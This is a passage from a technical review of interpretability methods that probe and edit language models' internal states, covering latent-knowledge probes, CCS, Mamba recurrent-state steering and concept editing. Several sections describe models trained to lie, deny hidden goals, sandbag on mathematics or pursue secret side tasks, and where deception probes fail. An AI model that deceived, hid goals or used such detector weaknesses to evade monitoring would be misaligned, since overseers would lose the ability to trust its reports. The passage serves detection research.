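One approach is to train a probe on the model's internal numbers to predict the "safe" or "unsafe" labels that people give to scenes they can check. People can label a scene reliably only if its cameras work, so in every training scene, "the people are safe", "the footage looks safe" and "a human would call this safe" have the same label. The probe could learn any of the three and score perfectly. The three differ only when someone has tampered with the cameras, and nobody has labels for those scenes to check the probe against.

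Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) add, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, that there is no well-defined way to label what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think they know. When the model is wrong about a question and the label is right, a probe that matches the label isn't detecting the model's knowledge.

### Models that err on cue

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a test in which the experimenters know the right answers but train the probe only where the model is truthful. They fine-tuned transformers on 12 yes-or-no tasks, using correct answers when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and systematically wrong ones when it contained "Bob".

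In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The model should therefore answer "True" for Alice and "False" for Bob when given 21 + 14 = 35, and the reverse when given 21 + 14 = 45. In another task, Bob places a city in the Northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

The team called the easiest quarter of each task's questions easy and the hardest quarter hard. In the addition task, for example, difficulty depends on the size of the smaller number. The main test trains a probe on Alice's easy questions and applies it to Bob's hard ones. This imitates the situation of a supervisor who can check easy answers and wants to know the truth about hard ones, which the model may get wrong on purpose or because of its training.

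The probe can succeed only if the model represents the correct answer similarly whichever name is in the prompt. If the hidden state encoded only the named character's answer, a probe trained on Alice's prompts would output Bob's wrong answers on Bob's prompts.

Mallen and colleagues measured success as the share of a gap that the probe closes:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{probe}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

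The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts, and the floor is the score of one trained on Bob's mistaken labels in Bob's prompts. Averaged over the models and tasks, the floor was 0.53, the ceiling was 0.87, and the best probe scored 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap when it was trained on all of Alice's questions, easy and hard, and tested on all of Bob's.

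Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth in Bob's prompts, while probes on late layers sometimes followed the model's false output. The team therefore used the earliest layer that kept at least 95% of the best layer's margin over 0.5 on held-out questions similar to the training questions. For example, if the best layer scored 0.90, they would use the earliest layer that scored at least 0.88.

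### Probes with labels and without

All the probes are linear. Each computes a score from one layer's vector h by taking its inner product with a weight vector w, and they differ in how they find w. Logistic regression adjusts w to predict the labels. The difference-in-means probe skips the fitting and subtracts the average vector for false examples from the average for true ones:

$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

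Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) multiplies this difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) tries to do without labels. Burns and colleagues proposed it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It uses contrast pairs, which are two copies of a question with opposite answers attached, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$). The researcher first standardises the "Yes" vectors and the "No" vectors separately, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe turns each vector into a probability p, and training minimises

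$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CCS}} = \sum_i \Big( \big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2 \Big)$$

The first term penalises probabilities for a statement and its negation that don't add up to 1. The second penalises probabilities that don't clearly favour one over the other. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 for both is consistent but gives 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

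The loss stays the same if "true" and "false" are swapped, so someone still needs a few labels to determine which end of the scale means "true". A simpler related method, contrastive representation clustering (CRC), subtracts the two vectors in each pair and takes the direction along which these differences vary most.

Mallen and colleagues scored every probe by its AUROC. Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The true statement with 0.9 outranks all three false ones, and the other two true statements each outrank two. The true statement therefore ranks higher in seven of the nine possible pairs of one true and one false statement, which gives an AUROC of 7/9, or about 0.78. Only the order matters, so halving every score would not change the AUROC. Swapping the labels would give 2/9, or about 0.22, so an AUROC far below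 0.5 is also informative.

### Mamba compared with a transformer

Paulo and colleagues repeated the quirky-model test with Mamba 2.8B and BTLM-3B, a transformer of similar size also trained on the SlimPajama dataset. They fine-tuned each model on eleven of the tasks. The probe columns give the average AUROC for probes trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, except in the two rows for probes trained on all contexts.

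| Method | Mamba, probe | BTLM, probe | Mamba, anomaly | BTLM, anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| LDA | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| CCS | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| CCS, trained on all contexts | 0.54 | 0.54 | – | – |
| CRC | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
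| CRC, trained on all contexts | 0.69 | 0.66 | – | – |

Two numbers here differ from the paper's summary table. The table lists 0.52 for BTLM's logistic regression on contrast pairs, but that is the score for the last task alone, and the eleven task scores in the appendix average 0.71. The table also lists 0.82 instead of 0.79 for Mamba's LDA anomaly detector.

The anomaly columns concern a more modest aim, which is to flag answers that deserve distrust without working out the right ones. Paulo and colleagues collected the probe outputs from all layers into one vector x for each prompt. They then measured its distance from the mean μ of Alice's easy prompts, allowing for their normal spread Σ:

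$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)}$$

The score is the AUROC of this distance at separating Bob's hard questions from Alice's. Mamba did slightly worse than BTLM with every method.

Mamba's knowledge looks slightly easier to extract than BTLM's on average, but most of its lead in the first row comes from SciQ, a set of science questions. SciQ accounts for 0.24 of the 0.30 by which Mamba's eleven difference-in-means scores exceed BTLM's in total. Little was hidden in that task anyway, because Mamba's output still ranked the answers to Bob's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.89. Mamba's lead with logistic regression is more consistent, appearing on ten of the eleven tasks, though multiplication accounts for almost half of the total.

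Three other tasks also test very little. On judging whether a city is a capital, on deciding whether one sentence implies another, and on modular addition, Mamba's output was exactly as accurate for Bob as for Alice. The fine-tuning had opened no gap for a probe to close. The tasks where it had worked well are more informative:

| Task | Mamba's output for Alice | Mamba's output for Bob | Difference-in-means probe for Bob |
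|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of books | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| Subtraction | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Addition | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Hemisphere | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Squaring | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

In the first three, the model's output for Bob ranked false answers above true ones, and a probe trained without any of Bob's prompts mostly corrected the ranking. This is good evidence that a recurrent language model can hold a correct answer internally while giving a wrong one. The probe failed on squaring, where it did hardly better than guessing for Bob, even though Mamba could distinguish true answers from false ones reasonably well for Alice.

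Paulo and colleagues don't report a classifier trained on the text alone. Such a classifier might do nearly as well as the probe on the sentiment task, where the probe scored 0.98. Subtraction and matching authors to books would be much harder for it.

These probes all read the residual stream rather than the recurrent state. Their results show that information about the truth reaches the last token of Bob's prompt, but not what form it took in the state. When Mamba reads "21 + 14 = 45", it could check the sum immediately and store the verdict, or store the three numbers and check them at the last token. The probe would succeed either way, but in the second case the state would not have carried the verdict that the researcher wants to extract.

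### Prominent features and the objection to CCS

Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions behaves consistently under negation, although CCS rests on the hope that few features other than truth do. If a feature h is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, a probe can output $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero whether h represents "the statement is true" or "the question has an even number of letters".

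They then tested whether such probes arise in practice. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and gave them to Chinchilla, a transformer with 70 billion parameters. Unsupervised methods classified the reviews' sentiment well without the extra word, but their accuracy fell to 50% when it was added. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead detected "Banana" with 100% accuracy.

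A more realistic version inserted the sentence "Alice thinks it is positive" or its opposite, again at random. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion. In a third version, Alice gave no opinion on the question, but earlier examples showed that she always misclassified texts about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes reproduced her mistake, while the other unsupervised methods mostly got the right answer.

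The theorem proves only that such probes exist. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that training might still favour the truth, but their experiments show that it doesn't do so reliably. Burns offered a different defence, arguing that if a model has only a handful of truth-like features, one can list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from tracking what many different groups believe.

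Mallen and colleagues provide some support for CCS. When they trained it only on Alice's prompts, it rarely switched to following Bob's answers, whereas supervised probes on late layers sometimes did. The advantage of not needing labels is that CCS can be trained on both characters' prompts, but doing so cut the recovered gap from 0.54 to 0.15. They conclude that the method's strength is that it tends to find features that don't depend on the character, and that a supervised probe with the same tendency would be better.

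The Mamba results fit the objection. CCS scored 0.71 when trained on only Alice's prompts and 0.54 when trained on both Alice's and Bob's. In the mixed set, the name is a yes-or-no feature of the question, so by the theorem a probe that detects it would have zero loss. Such a probe would give all of Bob's questions the same answer and score 0.5. Nobody has checked whether this happened. CRC's score fell only from 0.71 to 0.69 with the same change, so if the name did mislead CCS, it was not the main way in which the pairs differed.

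### When a truth probe points the wrong way

A supervised probe can succeed by detecting what the model is about to write instead of what it knows. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gave transformers a secret bit, then had either an ally or a rival ask for it. The model was supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Each prompt assigned random letters to the two answers, so a probe couldn't succeed by detecting which letter the model was about to write.

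Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train a Gemma-2-9B model until it lied about a bit to every rival. A probe trained on ally prompts to predict the bit's true value scored an AUROC of 0.006 on rival prompts at the last layer. The vectors still encoded the true value, since a second probe, trained on ally and rival prompts together, scored 1.000 on them.

On ally prompts, "the secret bit" and "the answer the model should give" have identical labels, so training a probe on one is the same as training it on the other. On rival prompts the labels are opposite, so any probe's AUROCs for the bit and for the prescribed answer must add up to 1, just as swapping the labels turned 7/9 into 2/9 above. The 0.006 therefore shows only that the probe had learned the prescribed answer, or something close to it.

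In the middle layers, the ally-trained probes did predict the bit correctly, which matches the pattern in quirky models. The second probe had about twice as many training examples and needed labelled lies, which a supervisor may not have. The bit was also in the prompt, so the probe may have read a retained copy. When an instructed version of the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers, the probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers. This is better evidence that the probe read something the model had computed.

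Jayabahu's inferred bit would be a better target than a stated bit for a probe on a recurrent state, because a linear probe can't compute the inferred bit from the two features that determine it.

### Deception probes on current models

Results for deception probes have varied widely. According to Jayabahu, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues obtained scores of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception in 2025, while Taufeeque and colleagues found an average of 0.376 in 2026 outside the training domain, after further reinforcement learning.

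Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) made the largest attempt so far to detect models' lies with probes, in *Telling FIBS*. They defined a lie narrowly, as a statement that the model takes to be false, and collected 163,016 conversations. Nearly all the lies contradict a well-known fact or something earlier in the same conversation, so the labels don't depend on which model reads the conversation. They then trained four kinds of probe, from an average of linear probes to a small transformer that attends across tokens and layers. All four read the residual stream at six depths.

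One method for monitoring an agent appends a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" after each of its actions. It runs the model with the answer "No" and with the answer "Yes", and uses the difference between the two probe scores. On two benchmarks of agents with a secret side task, the best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980. The strongest monitors that read only the agent's actions reached 0.977 and 0.976, but they are large language models and take far more compute to run.

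Withheld knowledge is a harder test, because readers can't tell from the text alone whether the model is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B that they or other researchers had fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. In one comparison, two versions denied having the same goal, but only one had it. A probe trained on neither version's denials separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. The median across the eight versions was 0.908.

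A much simpler method did about as well, with a median score of 0.913. It asks the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compares the probabilities the model gives to "Yes" and "No". The output probabilities thus contained information that was missing from the model's generated text, so any claim about latent knowledge needs this baseline too.

The probe scored only 0.63 on a version trained to deliberately do badly at mathematics, but 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the behaviour. The team suspects that without the example, the model didn't represent the goal at that moment. A probe on a recurrent state would also be unable to detect a goal that the state didn't represent when the probe was applied.

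In another version, the model promotes a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers and behaves normally for free users. The probe caught 94% of its denials to enterprise customers at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 2% of the same denials to free users. A model may therefore "know" something in one context and not in another. Results from the quirky models had seemed to make this possibility less worrying.

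*Rift* (2026) trained a linear probe on honest and false answers to 12 questions in one subject: geography, science or history. Whichever subject it was trained on, the probe scored 1.000 on the other two. Even a perfect score can mean little, though, because the lies came from a fixed template, and the paper concedes that the probe may have learned to recognise it. A classifier trained on the text alone would have exposed this shortcut.

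Several of the models that Hollinsworth and colleagues monitored, including the larger Qwen3.5 models and Nemotron-3, are hybrids. Deception probes evidently work on models with recurrent layers, but these results, like the Mamba 2.8B results, leave the recurrent state unexplored.

### Models that describe activations in words

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. LatentQA and Activation Oracles, which *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes as decoders trained to interpret activations, take a model's internal vectors as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. A researcher can ask an open question, such as what goal the model is pursuing, without collecting labels for every possible goal.

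Hollinsworth and colleagues used activation oracles to examine the mathematics model that their probe had missed. Together with other checks, the oracles supported the view that the probe was right and the goal was not active in those prompts. This evidence is useful, but oracles and probes read the same kind of vector, so both could miss the same things. White-box methods more generally have not always helped. The same paper cites a 2026 finding by Sheshadri and colleagues that such methods did not improve the performance of an agent that audits models for hidden behaviour.

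As with Patchscopes, the decoder can add knowledge of its own. Training makes this more likely, because the decoder learns which answers usually go with which vectors. A decoder for the recurrent state would also have to accept much larger inputs.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a truth or deception probe on the recurrent state of Mamba, RWKV or a hybrid. In the closest work, Yarden and colleagues used linear probes to read a profession from Mamba-2's states. The prompt had stated the profession, so their result concerns memory rather than the truth of an answer. But it shows that linear probes are practical on more than a million state values.

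Most of the experiment already exists. It would reuse the quirky Mamba 2.8B models, train on Alice's easy questions and test on Bob's hard ones:

1. Keep the eight tasks in which Mamba's output is less accurate for Bob than for Alice.
2. At the last token of each prompt, save the residual vector and the recurrent state of every layer, and leave out the convolutional state.
3. Train difference-in-means and logistic probes on the residual stream, on the state and on both together. Standardise every number first, then divide each source by the square root of its length, so that the state's 81,920 numbers don't swamp the residual stream's 2,560.
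4. Choose the layer for each probe on Alice's held-out easy questions.
5. Score the probes on all of Bob's hard questions, and separately on those where Alice and Bob disagree. On the second set, an AUROC near 1 means that the probe follows the truth, and one near 0 means that it follows Bob.

The text-only control would be a classifier trained on the words and text characters of the same prompts. A probe on the state of an untrained Mamba would be a useful second control, and the comparison should also include the trained Mamba's probabilities for the two answers. A probe trained on both characters' prompts with correct labels, as in Jayabahu's experiment, would test whether a linear map can recover the truth from the state at all.

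As with the lenses, a fair comparison also needs a version that reads the residual stream at earlier tokens, to test whether the state holds more information in general or only more from the past.

| Result on Bob's hard questions | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The state probe beats the residual probe and both text controls | Strong evidence that the state holds the truth in a readable form |
| The combined probe beats either source alone | The state adds something that the residual stream lacks at that token |
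| The state probe fails, but the one trained on both characters succeeds | The state holds the truth, but training on Alice picked out another feature |
| Both state probes do no better than the text controls | Evidence against a linearly readable verdict in the state |

With 1,000 test questions, half of them true, an AUROC of 0.78 has a standard error of about 0.015, so a lead of 0.03 on a single task would be weak evidence. Consistency across tasks matters more. If the two sources were equally good, a given one would beat the other on at least seven of the eight tasks only 3.5% of the time.

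The arithmetic prompts allow an extra test because the name comes after the equation. Just before the name, Mamba's state is identical in Alice's and Bob's versions, so any probe that can read the truth there works for both. Finding such a probe would mean that Mamba checks the equation while processing it and stores whether it is correct. If the truth becomes readable only at the last token, the state has probably carried the numbers instead. In the hemisphere task, the name comes before the city, so the state can already differ between Alice and Bob when Mamba processes the question.

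For hybrids, the identical denials are a better starting point than Alice and Bob, because a classifier that reads only the text must score 0.5 when true and false denials use the same words. The attention cache would still make a failed probe of the state hard to interpret.

Paulo and colleagues have already computed a simple probe direction for the recurrent state. In their steering experiments, they used the difference-in-means formula: they averaged the state over answers that showed a behaviour, such as hallucination, and subtracted the average over answers that did not. They didn't report how well this vector would classify new examples.

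## Changing the state to test whether the extracted content is used

A probe or lens can read information that the model doesn't use to produce its output. Suppose a layer stores a city's name in each of two state numbers, and its readout C gives the second number zero weight at every token. A probe can read the city from either number, but only changing the first can alter the model's output. A model may also store several copies of a fact, so it may still answer correctly after one is removed.

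Something like this may happen in Mamba-2. The state lens recovered intermediate concepts from it better than any lens on the residual stream. At each token in each of the 33 middle layers, Wang and Reid then found and removed up to ten word directions that best described the state. The model still gave the correct answer in all 37 cases where it had done so before. This test gave no evidence that the model needed the content the lens recovered, but the model may have kept that content elsewhere, since ten directions are very few in a state of 655,360 numbers.

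### Edit, run on, compare

A test of whether the model uses what a probe or lens has read takes four steps:

1. Choose in advance what the edit should do, such as making "Brazil" more likely than "Canada".
2. Run the model to the chosen token and change the state along the direction that the probe or lens reads.
3. Let the model continue from the changed state and record the output.
4. Repeat the run with random directions, giving each random edit the same length as the real one at the same layer and token.

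The random edits are necessary because any large enough change to the state will disrupt the output. If the real edit produces "Brazil" in 40 of 100 trials and random edits of the same length produce it in one, the direction must matter. This test is still fairly easy to pass, because in a state of hundreds of thousands of numbers, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction the model uses. Reversing the edit or using the directions of unrelated words is a stricter control.

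Edits to a recurrent state also accumulate. If a head keeps 90% of its state at each token and a researcher adds the same vector every time, the total change approaches ten times that vector. Two methods that make equally large edits at one token can therefore change the state by very different amounts overall.

### State steering

The earlier experiments on LSTMs edited the state to correct verb agreement or set the sentiment of a review. Paulo and colleagues applied the idea to chat-tuned versions of Mamba 2.8B and RWKV-5 7B. They used pairs of multiple-choice prompts for seven behaviours, including hallucination, sycophancy and survival instinct. The first prompt in each pair ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the second ends with the letter of the other answer. For each layer, they averaged the states at the answer letter over each set of prompts, then subtracted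 the second average from the first to get a steering vector. If one number in the state averages 0.8 over the answers that show the behaviour and 0.5 over the others, its entry in the vector is 0.3. They multiplied the vector by a factor, usually between −3 and 3, and added the result to the state, so a factor of 2 would raise this number by 0.6.

Steering the residual stream in the same way changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, the transformer of similar size. Adding vectors to the state also shifted the answers of both recurrent models. Steering the state and the residual stream together usually had a slightly larger effect than steering only one, but for every behaviour it was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. For survival instinct in Mamba, adding the state edit to the residual edit slightly weakened the response.

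Paulo and colleagues suggest that this is because the residual edit already changes the state. Each recurrent layer uses the residual stream to compute what it writes to the state, so some of the steering vector reaches the state that way. Measuring effects as probabilities may also contribute. An edit that raises a probability from 0.80 to 0.90 multiplies the odds by 2.25. Two such edits together raise it to only about 0.95, a gain of 0.15 instead of 0.20, even if neither interferes with the other. Measuring the change in log-odds would remove this effect.

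State steering can also control the content of a longer text. To get a story about dogs in French, the researchers subtracted RWKV-5's state after "Write in English." from its state after "Use French." and added half the difference to the model's state once, just before the response. The model wrote a French story about a dog called Harry. Residual-stream steering normally requires adding the vector at every generated token, but a recurrent state carries the edit forward. The French words also enter the state as the model writes them, so the story may stay in French after the edit has mostly decayed.

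These stories are selected examples, and some edits were too strong. In the extended version, when Paulo and colleagues steered towards the style of a text message with a factor of 2, the whole story became "U ok?". The French vector also comes from the model's memory of an instruction, so its success shows that RWKV-5 acts on instructions stored in its state, but not that it uses conclusions it has worked out itself.

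### Replacing one concept with another

Wang and Reid tried to replace one concept with another. The Jacobian lens gives every word a direction in the state, and a small step in that direction raises the word's score on average. Let the unit vectors a and b be the directions of the source word, such as "Canada", and the target word, such as "Brazil". The activation of the state x along the source direction is the inner product a · x.

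Coordinate exchange swaps the activations along the two directions. With directions of equal length, this is the same as reflecting the state:

$$x' = x - 2\,\frac{d \cdot x}{d \cdot d}\, d, \qquad d = b - a$$

An older method, signed transfer, removes the source activation and adds the same amount along the target direction: $x' = x + (a \cdot x)(b - a)$. Wang and Reid's new method, the sign-guarded edit, uses the size of the source activation and ignores its sign:

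$$x' = x + |a \cdot x|\,(b - a)$$

The three methods differ most when the source activation is negative. The table covers the case where the two directions are perpendicular, and it lists the source activation before the target activation.

| Edit | Starting from (0.5, 0.2) | Starting from (−0.5, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate exchange | (0.2, 0.5) | (0.2, −0.5) |
| Signed transfer | (0, 0.7) | (0, −0.3) |
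| Sign-guarded | (0, 0.7) | (−1.0, 0.7) |

When the target activation is 0.2 and the source activation is 0.5, all three edits raise the target. If the source activation is −0.5 instead, exchange lowers the target to −0.5 and signed transfer lowers it to −0.3, while the guarded edit raises it to 0.7. Exchange raises the target only when the source activation is initially larger than the target activation.

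Repeating the guarded edit can also make the change larger. Without decay or new writes in between, a second edit would move the state from (−1.0, 0.7) to (−2.0, 1.7), and a third would move it to (−4.0, 3.7). Wang and Reid edit the state at every token of the prompt, so some of the method's success may come from the size of the accumulated change.

### Naming a concept and reasoning with it

Wang and Reid tested the edits on two tasks. In the naming task, they prompted the model to name a member of a category, such as a country. They chose a target that the unedited model ranked outside its top ten, and counted an edit as successful if it brought the target into the top five.

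The two-step task requires the model to use the new concept. For example, when the model has to give Einstein's first name, an edit from "Einstein" to "Newton" succeeds only if the model answers "Isaac". In the table, both methods edit the state and the residual stream together, except in the last column and for Pythia, which has only a residual stream.

| Model | Naming, exchange | Naming, guarded | Two-step, exchange | Two-step, guarded | Two-step, guarded, state only |
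|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 85 of 446 | 426 of 446 | 6 of 90 | 4 of 90 | 1 of 90 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 114 of 335 | 333 of 335 | 7 of 90 | 6 of 90 | 2 of 90 |
| Mamba-3 SISO 1.5B | 207 of 728 | 677 of 728 | 6 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 16 of 90 |
| Nemotron 3.5 hybrid | 130 of 621 | 621 of 621 | 15 of 90 | 1 of 90 | 5 of 90 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 242 of 399 | 298 of 399 | 5 of 90 | 2 of 90 | – |

Guarded edits made Mamba-2 name the target in 333 of 335 trials, compared with 114 for exchange. Random edits of matched size succeeded in at most 7 trials in any of the models. Editing only Mamba-2's state succeeded in 258 trials with the guarded edit, one with exchange and none with signed transfer. Signed transfer and the guarded edit have the same size at any given state, so the sign matters. The guard is not always an improvement, since signed transfer succeeded in all 399 trials in Pythia.

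Further controls on Mamba-2's state help separate the effect of the edit's direction from that of its size. Reversing the guarded edit produced no successes. An edit fixed at a small fraction of the state's length succeeded in only 49 of 335 trials, but it still raised the target's ranking in 332. The direction is therefore right in almost every trial, but most of the 258 successes depend on larger edits.

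Naming is a weak test of whether the model uses a concept, because the lens picks directions for their tendency to make the model write a word. The two-step task is more informative, and exchange gave the requested answer there in only 5 to 15 of 90 trials, depending on the model. Failed exchanges usually left the first token unchanged. Guarded edits more often made the model output the new concept itself. In the Einstein example, all four recurrent models answered "Newton".

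As with the lens readings, a low score may mean either that the model does not use the concept or that the model is weak. Even Mamba-3 answered only 27 of the 90 questions correctly before the edits.

Mamba-3 provides the best evidence that a pure recurrent model uses the concepts in its state. Guarded edits to the state alone produced the requested answer in 16 trials, while random edits did so in one. The unedited model had failed 15 of those 16 trials. For example, an edit from "elephant" to "snake" on a question about an animal's nose changed the answer to "tongue". In a separate test, signed transfer in the state worked on 14 of the 29 questions that Mamba-3 had answered correctly.

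Editing Mamba-3's residual stream as well reduced the 16 successes to none. In 11 of those trials, the model named the concept instead, answering "snake" rather than "tongue". The combined push towards the word may be so strong that the model writes it before it can use it. A Mamba-1 trial from the naming task suggests that joint edits can also be too large. Editing the residual stream alone ranked "Brazil" first and editing the state alone ranked it second, but editing both dropped it to rank 11,560. Wang and Reid could not test these explanations because they did not save the concept's probability in the two-step trials. Repeating the joint edits at a range of sizes would help test them.

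No edit to Mamba-2's state produced more than 2 correct two-step answers out of 90, and random edits produced 1. Together with the removal test, this gives almost no sign so far that Mamba-2 reasons with what the lens reads from its state, even though those readings are among the clearest.

### Asking the model to name an injected word

Wang and Reid also inserted the direction of a word into the state and asked the model to report it. They told the model that a researcher may inject a concept into its activations, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. They supplied the answer from "Yes, I detect an injected thought" up to the point where the word should appear, and counted a success if the injected word was the model's most probable next token.

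| Model | Injected into the state | Injected into the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 0 of 99 | 0 of 99 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 4 of 99 | 0 of 99 |
| Mamba-3 SISO 1.5B | 49 of 101 | 6 of 101 |
| Nemotron 3.5 hybrid | 93 of 99 | 0 of 99 |

In the first trial, the injected word was "lightning". Mamba-3 and Nemotron both ranked it first, up from 18,967th and 25,338th without the injection. In these two models, a word's direction can evidently influence the output through the state, but mostly not through the residual stream.

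The experiment doesn't show that the models detect the injection, since they never had to choose between yes and no. The injected vector was also eight times the average length of the activations it was added to. An inserted word can reach the output at that size, but the content a model stores naturally is much weaker and may not. Running the prompt with no injection and letting the model begin its own answer would test detection directly.

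### Replacing a single write

The edits described so far change what has accumulated in the state. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) instead changes one write to the state at a time. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input as a sum of a few entries, called atoms, from a learned dictionary. Researchers can guess what an atom represents by looking at the texts that activate it.

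Ordinary sparse autoencoders have vectors as atoms, but each of Gated DeltaNet's writes is an outer product $k v^\top$, a rank-1 matrix whose rows are all multiples of $v^\top$. WriteSAE gives its atoms the same form, $\hat{k}\hat{v}^\top$, so that an atom can replace one of the model's writes. In a head with a 128 × 128 state, 256 numbers specify such an atom, instead of the 16,384 needed for an arbitrary matrix.

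Young trained the autoencoder on states from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet layers. One atom responds to pieces of newly introduced proper nouns, and another to punctuation next to the numerals in a list. To test the atoms, Young chose tokens that activate an atom, replaced the model's write at each token with the atom at its measured strength, and let the model continue. Young then measured the KL divergence between the new output distribution and the original one. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions, inserting the atom gave a smaller divergence than only deleting the write. Inserting a random atom usually gave a larger divergence than deletion.

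Deletion is an easy baseline to beat. If W is the model's write and A is the atom that replaces it, A is closer to W than zero is whenever $2\,A \cdot W > A \cdot A$. At a cosine similarity of 0.26, the average for atoms that Young classes as resembling the model's writes, this holds for any atom up to about half the write's length. Atoms nearly perpendicular to the writes also beat deletion 89.0% of the time, compared with 91.4% for those that resemble them. When Young scaled one of the perpendicular atoms up to the write's full length, it disturbed the output 13 times as much as deletion did.

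The effect sizes are also hard to reconcile. Deleting one write in layer 9 gave a median divergence of 1.09, but deleting every write matched by one class of atoms raised the average loss by only 0.005 bits per token. The paper's medians for individual atoms are below 0.001. The win rates are therefore easier to interpret than the divergences.

A more direct experiment removed a single atom's contribution at the 150 positions where the atom was active, which lowered the probability of the most affected token by a median of 11%. Adding the contribution at positions where the atom was normally inactive had no significant effect.

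### Predicting the effect of a write

Young also derived a formula for how much an added matrix $\varepsilon\hat{k}\hat{v}^\top$ changes a word's score at a later token t:

$$\Delta\text{score} \approx \varepsilon\, G\, (\hat{k} \cdot q_t)\, (\hat{v} \cdot u)$$

G is the product of the forget gates since the write, which is the share of the added matrix that survives decay. The query $q_t$ determines how much of the added matrix the head reads at token t. The vector u is the word's row of the unembedding, expressed in the head's coordinates. It determines how strongly the content the head reads favours that word.

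If a write of strength ε = 2 is followed by three tokens with forget gates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.75, then G = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.54. If the key's inner product with the query is 0.5 and the value's inner product with the word's vector is 1.5, the word's score rises by 2 × 0.54 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.81. This multiplies the word's odds by about 2.25, raising a probability of 10% to about 20% if no other score changes. If the query is perpendicular to the key, the write has no predicted effect at that token.

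The formula ignores Gated DeltaNet's overwriting step, which is reasonable only if later keys are nearly perpendicular to the added one. It also leaves out most of the processing in the layers above. Young reports that the formula predicts measured score changes with a median R² of 0.98 and says it has no fitted parameters. But the derivation in the appendix fits a separate scale factor for each combination of prompt, atom and token, which makes a close match much easier to achieve.

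A more demanding test used the formula to choose a direction for a single edit. The score moved the right way in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.16, so the predictions accounted for less than 3% of the variation in how much the score changed. The formula is more useful for choosing the direction of an edit than for predicting the size of its effect.

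Young then tried to make the model produce chosen words. Each edit was applied to three consecutive writes to the state, at three times the normal size. For words that the model had initially ranked between 100 and 1,000, the share that appeared in the next 20 tokens rose from 33.3% to 100%. The share over all 1,200 trials rose from 8.3% to 25.0%. This group's 300 trials account for all of that 25.0%, so the edit never succeeded with the other three groups, which included both rare and frequent words. Doubling the size of the edit lowered the overall share to 16.7%.

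### Where WriteSAE fails

The method did not carry over reliably to a larger Qwen model. In the head tested in Qwen3.5-4B, atoms beat deletion only 48% of the time, no better than chance, and the formula predicted score changes worse than a constant would. Yet the larger model's autoencoder reconstructed the state more accurately than the smaller model's. Accurate reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that the parts of the reconstruction can replace the model's own writes.

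One edit did work in the 4B model. Strengthening features linked to sentence boundaries, ten per head, reduced line breaks from 16.8 to 11.2 per 400 tokens, while strengthening random features did not reduce them. A similar edit for proper nouns in another layer had no effect.

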